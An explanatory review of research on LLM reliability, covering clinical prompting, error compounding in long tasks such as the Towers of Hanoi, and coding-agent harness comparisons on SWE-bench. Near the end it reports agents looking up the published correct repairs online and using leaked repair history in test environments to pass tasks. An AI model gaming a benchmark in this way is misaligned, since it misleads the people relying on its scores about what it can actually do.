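Results on clinical cases are even less consistent. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, used 36 textbook cases that each require a series of decisions. Medprompt raised GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests from 30.8% to 50.7%, but lowered its score for listing possible diagnoses from 71.1% to 56.0%. Examples similar to the case being tested were not reliably better than random ones. Only about eleven cases (30%) were set aside as examples, so even the closest match may not have been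 very similar. The main score counted the right options a model selected and did not penalise wrong ones, so a prompt that encouraged longer lists could raise it. Few of the differences were statistically significant.

Prompts that structure the reasoning can still help weaker models. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested such prompts on small models and GPT-4o-mini, using questions about clinical trial reports. The prompts raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 14 points.

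In September 2026, *Synthetic Hospital* compared four kinds of prompt on artificial patient records. A prompt without examples was best for retrieving information, one with examples for imaging, chain of thought for diagnosis, and a structured prompt for summaries. Mistral 3 with chain of thought outperformed GPT 5.3 with a plain prompt. However, the comparison was a pilot with 75 items, so a pass rate has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points. With four prompts compared on each task, some will also come out best by chance.

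### What exam questions leave out

The question about the runner supplies every relevant finding and four possible answers, but a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises that require these decisions. The model being tested starts with a few sentences about the patient, and a second model with the full case file reveals findings only on request. GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% of the cases correctly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 78.6%, but ordered tests costing $7,850 per case.

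The researchers also built a harness in which one model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for contrary evidence and one who questions expensive tests. With o3 it scored 81.9% and cut the cost to $4,735. Only the saving was statistically significant, not the gain in accuracy. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431, while the panel asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the right one for $795. The prompt for plain o3 told it to order enough tests and did not mention cost, so adding a sentence about cost might have achieved some of the saving without a panel.

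These exercises still rely on a partner who answers every question accurately. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. Participants had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do in ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain (Reuters, 2026). Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever else they liked, such as a web search. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the chatbot users identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, no better than the control group.

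## How errors accumulate over long tasks, and the million-step Towers of Hanoi

A medical exam question needs one right answer, but an agent that edits a codebase may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a mistake. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to one half gives the length by which half of the runs have failed:

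n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Half of runs fail by step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long.

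Real agents violate both assumptions. They repair some of their mistakes, so they can finish longer tasks. If an agent with 99% accuracy repaired nine out of ten errors, it would do as well as one with 99.9% accuracy and no repairs. Actual repair rates are probably lower. *MASIF* (2026), a study of local errors in multi-agent systems, found that agents corrected their own errors immediately or in the next turn in 20.3% of cases and worked around them in another 14.3%.

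Errors are also correlated. If they are concentrated in a few runs, more runs finish without an error than the formula predicts, but if the model always fails at the same step, no run finishes without one.

### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

A long task can fail because of a bad plan, a missing fact, or a slip in carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured only the slips by giving models both the plan and the facts. Their prompt contained a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. If the total was 12 and the next word stood for −40, the right reply was −28.

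Of the seven models in the main experiment, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Larger models went longer without a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, made one within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per step would produce that result, but the model started close to 100%, so its accuracy must have fallen during the runs.

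Accuracy might have fallen because the growing context made the task harder, or because the model's earlier mistakes led to new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as right if it followed correctly from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning. It happens because a language model continues text in the way its context makes likely, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

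Larger models handled long histories better, and those with over 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors, an effect called self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers. Showing a model without reasoning only the most recent turns helped considerably. Telling models to check their previous total each turn gave mixed results, because the checking used up the context window and introduced new errors.

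In another test, Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single turn and looked for the longest list that a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With reasoning, the differences between models were large. The last column converts each length into the constant error rate that would produce it:

| Model | Longest list | Equivalent error rate per step |
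|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The conversion is rough, since a network can in theory add many numbers in parallel. The models are also from 2025, so the lengths probably understate what newer ones can do.

Agents show similar behavior on less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed descriptions of failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that 48% of the failures on simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on web shopping and 20% on questions for general assistants. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The classification is subjective, because an agent may also repeat itself for lack of a better plan.

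### The dispute over puzzles

Three months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had reported a more dramatic failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In one, the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

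Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks (31 moves). The reasoning models in the study began to fail at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves), and with more disks their accuracy fell almost to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made hardly any difference.

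Compounding explains some of this collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so at a constant error rate per move, it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time would then solve seven disks 81% of the time, eight 66% and ten 18%. The actual success rate fell faster, so the error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle. Claude also made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both.

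Critics objected to the design of the experiments. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, calculated that each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not 13. Some models also stopped early and wrote that this was to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

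His other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable cases and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models mostly failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and that the models made mistakes in Hanoi long before reaching any token limit. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40.

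Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested directly whether output length explains the failures on Towers of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and restarted it from the position it had reached. It still began to struggle at around eight disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end. In River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With ten trials per setting, the exact success rates are uncertain, but the contrast is large enough to show that length is a poor guide to difficulty.

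Both sides of the dispute can be right about what their evidence shows. A correct program shows that the weights hold the algorithm, and a wrong list of moves shows that the model cannot reliably carry it out step by step. Anyone who only needs the moves is better off asking for the program. But many long tasks have no such program, so the model's error rate per step matters for them.

### Twenty disks, one move per call

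One way to lower that error rate is to divide the task. Least-to-most prompting, introduced in 2022, has a model split a problem into smaller ones and solve them in turn. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) write in *LEAD* that methods of this kind usually keep all the work in a single response, so every earlier mistake stays in the model's context. MAKER, the system Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead makes a separate model call for every move and deletes everything else the model has written. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

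Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest, the model should move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 in place. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. With four disks, for example, the position after a move of disk 2 might be [[4, 3], [1], [2]], with each peg listed from bottom to top. The correct reply moves disk 1 from the second peg to the third and gives the new position as [[4, 3], [], [2, 1]].

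Before counting a reply, the software discards it if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, which includes giving a position that doesn't contain all 20 disks exactly once. Meyerson and colleagues had found that replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In a typical long reply, the model misread the position early on and then contradicted itself repeatedly until it ran out of tokens. An earlier version of the software had repaired badly formatted replies, but these often contained faulty reasoning too, so it was better to discard them and ask again.

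The remaining replies are votes. Ordinary majority voting draws a fixed number of samples, but MAKER keeps sampling until one reply leads every other by k votes. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to a single rival. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The result is a sequence in which the rival wins. Because the winner always has exactly k more votes, the swapped sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), and all n steps with probability

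P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ⁿ

For p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 moves, the formula gives:

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong move per step | Chance of no mistakes in the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 increases the average number of votes per step from about 3.1 to 4.1. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the task's length, so a task a thousand times as long needs only a few more votes per step.

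This works only if each vote is on a small step. At 99% accuracy per step, a single call that makes 1,000 moves gets them all right about once in 23,000 tries, so voting on complete answers would take a very large number of samples.

Meyerson and colleagues chose their model by testing several on random steps. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, was the cheapest proprietary option for reaching the required reliability. They set k to 3, and the system made every move correctly. With an error rate of about one in a thousand, the formula gives a better than 99% chance of a perfect run. One successful run can't confirm such a high figure, but success would have been very unlikely if the error rate after voting had been much higher than predicted.

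The error rates also help to explain the Apple result. When Meyerson and colleagues used separate calls, the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. In the long responses that Shojaee and colleagues studied, the rate must have risen. The moves themselves do not get much harder with more disks, and the accumulated text of a single long response seems to cause many of the errors.

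### Hidden assumptions and human help

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that it is above one half, and that samples for the same step fail independently. The evidence mostly supported independence. In two runs over the same 10,000 random steps, no step was wrong both times. In the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected by chance, especially when the software accepted long or badly formatted replies. Discarding those replies reduced the number of these shared errors.

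One step took 18 rounds of voting. The third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. In several replies, the model read the list from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto disk 14. The right answer eventually won, but it would probably have lost if the mistake had been more common.

People also did much of the work before the run began. They divided the task into steps, gave every call a complete strategy (one that language models often suggest themselves when asked), and chose a puzzle in which 20 numbers and the previous move are all the information the next call needs about the current state. A half-repaired codebase can't be described so briefly, and the next step may depend on something the agent read an hour earlier.

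Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to have the model divide the task itself. To multiply large numbers, GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split each problem in two, and further calls voted on the proposals, on the solutions to the parts and on how to combine them. With more votes, accuracy reached 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones, well above that of a single call. This was only a small step towards ordinary work, because multiplication has an exact answer and an obvious way to divide the problem.

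### Harder steps and less tidy tasks

The method can fail even on another puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé tried single-step calls on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Most steps were easy, but from n = 12, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. If each call has a 0.4 chance of being right, voting until one move leads by 3 votes picks the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 reduces that to less than 2%. Different models struggled with different steps, so using several models might help.

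Their own solution, LEAD, gives the model a little more context at difficult moments. It first collects several independent proposals for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and takes a vote on what these longer sequences have as the current move. A bad move often leads to a dead end a few moves later, so the model has a chance to notice it and revise. These are o4-mini's success rates over 50 runs:

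| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| One step per call | 14% | 0% |
| One step per call, with voting | 76% | 16% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% |

LEAD also solved 76% of puzzles at n = 13. Dividing the task was therefore useful, but cutting it into the smallest possible steps removed information the model needed to catch its mistakes.

Carrying state over many steps introduces further errors. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a 128-bit code, through 196 tool calls. One copy of the model, the driver, had to carry four large numbers from call to call in a single conversation. With the better of two providers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code (62%) got it right. Another 71 runs produced no code, including some that the researchers had aborted during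 development. Counting these, 20% of all logged runs succeeded.

Runs usually failed unless the driver's earlier reasoning stayed in its context, whereas MAKER benefits from deleting everything. The difference is probably that MAKER writes out the complete position after each move, while the driver's reasoning held part of what it needed for the next call. In a harder version, other copies of the model also did the arithmetic, with a vote among three samples for each operation. The vote corrected most arithmetic errors, and nearly all the remaining failures came from the driver passing on a wrong number, a step that had no vote.

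In *DIANOIA* (2026), a vote among five samples added only 2.0 points on short programming tasks and 0.5 points on a test of function calls, partly because correct programs can differ in form. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) addresses this by grouping similar outputs before counting them, and applies step-by-step voting to three business uses. It reports a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability over a single agent. That is the ratio between the two error rates in its theory, 5% per action without voting and 3.4 per million with it, so the figure may come from the formula rather than from counted mistakes. The formula assumes independent errors, but language models often make the same errors.

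In office work, it can also be unclear where to divide a task. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, tested five ways of dividing the work of calculating value-added tax on transactions among agents. The broadest division produced 49 wrong results, most of which began with the choice of jurisdiction. Two intermediate divisions produced 34 each. The finest produced 46, of which 39 went wrong at the last step, where an agent had to reconcile the others' findings. The difference between 34 and 46 could be due to chance, but the shift of errors towards the last step is too large to be explained that way. In the Towers of Hanoi, each position already contains the result of all earlier moves, so there is nothing to reconcile at the end.

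## Coding agents on SWE-bench with the model held fixed

SWE-bench gives a coding agent long tasks that are not divided into steps in advance. Each task is to fix a real fault in an open-source software project. The agent gets a user's report of the fault and the code from before the repair, and it has to produce a patch, which is a list of changes to the code. The benchmark applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. The repair counts only if the tests that failed on the faulty code now pass and the tests that already passed still do.

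The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects. Much recent work uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers found clear and fairly tested. Researchers run the same model in several harnesses to see how much of a score comes from the harness.

### One bug fix, step by step

Most coding agents work in a loop popularized by ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and others at Princeton and Google published in 2022. In each round, the model writes a thought about what to do next, then chooses an action. On simulated household tasks, PaLM 540B's best success rate was 71% when the examples in its prompt contained thoughts and 45% when they contained only actions.

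Suppose the repository is the lamp shop's own software, and a customer reports that an order of exactly 25 lamps got no discount.

| Round | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the discount rule | `grep -rn "discount" .` | `pricing.py:12: if quantity > 25:  # discount` |
| 2 | Reproduce the fault | `python -c "from pricing import total; print(total(25))"` | 461.25 |
| 3 | "25 or more" needs `>=` | `sed -i 's/quantity > 25/quantity >= 25/' pricing.py` | (no output) |
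| 4 | Check the repair | Same command as in round 2 | 405.9 |
| 5 | Look for new faults | `pytest` | All tests pass |

The model then ends the loop, and the harness exports the changed line as a patch. One hidden test might check that 25 lamps cost 405.90 euros, and another that 24 lamps still cost the full price. If the invoice code repeats the faulty condition and the agent never looked there, a hidden test can fail even though every visible one passed.

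### What hand design achieved in 2024

*SWE-agent* (2024) started from the idea that a model needs a different interface from a human programmer. Its harness had a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, a search command with short summaries, and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with this interface and 11.0% with an ordinary command line. Removing or changing one part at a time gave these scores:

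| Change to the interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Editor accepts syntax errors | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search command | 15.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |

The agent did worse with a badly designed search command than with none. Six runs of the unchanged system scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so most of these drops are larger than the variation between runs.

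Agentless, a system from the same year, used a fixed workflow instead of the loop. The model first picked suspicious files from a list, then functions within them, then the lines to change. The system sampled many patches, discarded those that failed tests, and chose among the rest by vote. With GPT-4o it solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite for about $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% for about $2.50. Some of that lead probably came from sampling and voting, which SWE-agent did not use.

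These gains depended on the models of 2024. Liu and Han repeated part of the experiment in 2026 with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 45 hard tasks. Three runs with Claude Code unchanged each solved 35 or 36 tasks. Two runs without the file-editing tools solved 36 and 37. A run without the command line and a run with a release of Claude Code from a year earlier each solved 34. The sample is too small to rule out a small effect, but the results show no sign of the 8-point drop that GPT-4 Turbo had without an edit command. SWE-agent's developers now also offer mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line.

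### Seven models in three harnesses

Small differences between harnesses are hard to measure because agents' scores vary so much from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to zero did not help, since rounding and parallel computation still cause small differences. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions. A gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run is therefore weak evidence that one harness is better than another.

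In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with reruns for comparison and no internet access. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens of every call, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode also compact long conversations, while mini-SWE-agent stops when the context window is full.

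One task set, hard45, contained the 45 tasks that reviewers had judged to take a programmer more than an hour. These are the numbers solved, with reruns after the comma:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
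| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

No harness was consistently the best. A single run can easily be misleading. With HY4-Preview, a five-task gap between mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode disappeared in the rerun.

The other set, pool447, held the remaining 447 usable tasks, enough to put limits on small differences between harnesses. Averaged across the four models run on it, Claude Code solved 0.2 percentage points more tasks than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The limits are looser for single models, where the data exclude only differences of more than 5 points.

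On hard45, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did a switch of harness. A switch of model changed 26%. The agents' choice of files to edit followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means that two runs edited exactly the same files, reruns averaged 0.80, harness switches 0.79 and model switches 0.74. Liu and Han also checked whether each harness had tasks that it alone could reliably solve. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses disagreed on a task in both runs. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 cases, and the successful harness changed between runs in the other 7, which is about the split expected by chance.

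A single run can give a misleading comparison of harnesses, even with 445 scored tasks. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on pool447, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### The two large exceptions

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70.1% of pool447, while Claude Code solved 78.2% and mini-SWE-agent 79.3%. The likely cause of OpenCode's lower score is its cap of 32,000 tokens on a single response. When the cap cut the model off mid-reasoning, OpenCode did not ask it to continue. This ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed, mostly without any change to the code. Claude Code also cut the model off in 52 attempts but then prompted it to continue, and only one attempt ended at the cutoff.

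The follow-up tests were less conclusive. With a higher cap, OpenCode's successes on 73 affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076). With Claude Code's continuation prompt, OpenCode's success rate on 41 tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could also be due to chance. When Liu and Han excluded every task on which either harness had hit a limit, the gaps shrank to 3.4 and 4.6 points, so the cap may explain only about half of the deficit.

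With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on hard45, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent (90% interval 7 to 23), for reasons that are unclear. This was the largest of 21 comparisons on that task set, so chance has probably inflated the gap, and the same comparison on pool447 showed a difference of less than 2 points. Still, the differences between OpenCode and the other two harnesses varied across the seven models more than chance would predict, so a harness chosen from results on one model may be the wrong choice for another.

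Compaction had a limited effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent ran out of context on 11 of the hard tasks, and the other harnesses solved only 3 of them.

### Models in their vendor's own harness

Vendors adapt their harnesses to their own models, which could give those pairings an advantage. Arjmandi tested this in *Harness or Model?* (2026), a September revision of an earlier paper. He compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses with deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from many vendors. The 80 tasks came from private codebases and recent programming contests, and each setup attempted every task twice.

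Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals include effects of several points in either direction.

For Opus, the average hid opposite results on the two types of task:

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's harness | Neutral harness | Difference |
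|---|---|---|---|
| 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 |
| 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 |

Randomly shuffling the task labels rarely produced a contrast this large (p = 0.003). However, Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 showed no similar contrast. It solved every contest task in both harnesses and scored 1.6 points higher on repository tasks in OpenAI's harness. The task selection also exaggerates disagreement, since 24 of the 80 tasks were chosen because the two vendors' systems had disagreed on them in an earlier run.

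*Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, a blog post from November 2026 (micjm, 2026), suggests that weaker models depend more on their native harness. It compares results that the financial software company Ramp published for models in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. GPT-6 Luna fell from 52.4% to 42.6% in the generic harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 went from 73.4% to 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 67.8% to 71.2%. Across 13 models, those with higher scores on a general index of ability tended to lose less (p = 0.051).

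That p-value overstates the evidence, because micjm noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart and then tested it on the same numbers. Ability also accounted for only about 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, although their index scores are almost the same. In Liu and Han's data, the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, actually did best in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest harness.

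A model's score may depend as much on its familiarity with the harness as on its ability. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex CLI on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Leaderboard entries come from different submitters, so the two runs may have differed in more than the harness.

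### Gaps of more than 20 points

Other studies from 2026 found much larger differences. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran six harnesses with eight models on 106 office and software tasks. Average scores ranged from 52.4 for OpenClaw to 76.2 for NanoBot. Liu and Han object that such studies mostly rely on single runs, but each average here covers 848 attempts, far too many for run-to-run noise to produce such a gap. Part of the score came from a language model's rating of how the agent had worked, but task completion alone still ranged from 60.0% to 81.6%.

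The ranking changed in a later version of the benchmark with new tasks, models and software releases, where OpenClaw averages about 66 points over ten models on the general tasks and NanoBot about 60. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but only 25.9 in another harness, Goose, where it repeatedly called tools that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66.5 and 73.1 in all seven harnesses.

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran five general-purpose agents on 350 repair tasks in eight programming languages. The spread in the agents' scores was 27.4 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 12.5 points with GLM 5.1. Such agents need an adapter to connect them to the benchmark, and its quality strongly affects the score. With a minimal adapter, OpenClaw and GLM 5.1 solved 19.1% of the tasks, because the model had to write out the patch as text and a wrong line number could make it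 unusable. With the full adapter, which exported the patch from the edited files, the same pair solved 73.4%.

Liu and Han infer that part of the 27.4-point gap also reflects how well each harness was connected. That is possible, but all five harnesses in that comparison used the full adapter. Noise from single runs doesn't fully explain the gap either, because Zheng and colleagues later ran each setup three times, with seven harnesses, and still found a gap of 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash. With the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the harnesses scored between 71.5% and 81.7%.

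Bjarnason and colleagues also found a difference between harnesses too large to be noise. Over ten runs in each harness, Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in their own minimal one and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. Qwen3-32B instead did better in R2E-Gym, by about 6 points at temperature zero.

These results are consistent with Liu and Han's if harnesses differ mostly in how many points their faults lose. A model can lose 20 points or more when it cannot use its tools or its work never reaches the tests. Popular coding harnesses no longer have most of these faults with the models people commonly run in them, so choosing one over another makes little difference to the score.

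### What a harness costs

Harnesses with equal scores can have very different costs. These are the average costs per attempt in the runs by Liu and Han:

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard45 | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview, hard45 | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard45 | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 | 1.5 |
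| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, pool447 | ¥0.143 | ¥0.148 | ¥0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard45 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

The ratio for GLM-5.3-Flash rose to 4.0 in the rerun. Over both runs, Claude Code solved the task in 41 of 90 attempts, at ¥4.28 per solved task, and OpenCode in 36, at ¥1.36. The difference in solve counts could be chance.

An agent's token use depends on the fixed instructions in every call, the amount of history the harness keeps, and the number of steps. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took 88 steps on average and sent about 75,000 tokens in each, or 6.6 million in total. OpenCode took 55 steps of 35,000 tokens, or 1.9 million. mini-SWE-agent has short instructions, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and its growing history made it use the most tokens.

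Arjmandi found that the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. It was also slower, and with Opus it reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts, although 11 of those had already produced a correct patch. The Opus cost ratio is uncertain because token usage wasn't recorded for 58 runs. The true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness used the missing tokens.

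His first version, in August, reported ratios of 2.6 and 1.8 because of a token-counting error. Some software includes cached tokens in its count of input tokens, and some lists them separately. His program added cached tokens to the input count in both cases, so it recorded a run with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them cached, as 1,950.

A similar problem may affect the largest gap in token use in this literature. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran three harnesses with two models on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With the Qwen model, Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for an agent that resends its history with every call, so Goose's counter may have left out part of the input.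 Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the possible causes.

Extra tools can raise the cost without improving the result. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had agents build the same web application many times. With Claude Opus 4.7, a browser tool for testing the interface raised the median cost by 42% to 68% and left the functional score unchanged. Raising the model's reasoning effort by one level cost 9% to 29% more, and runs with no faults at the first attempt rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18.

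### Leaked repairs and scores near the ceiling

The correct repairs for SWE-bench's tasks are public, and agents with internet access look them up. In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the correct repair in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the attempts that fetched it, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models fetched it in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all of these results and cut off internet access.

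Even offline, an agent may have access to the repair. Zheng and colleagues found that the test environments for languages other than Python contained the project's later history, including the repair. After they removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 points lower and Kimi 2.6 5 points lower, and none of the eight models they tested improved.

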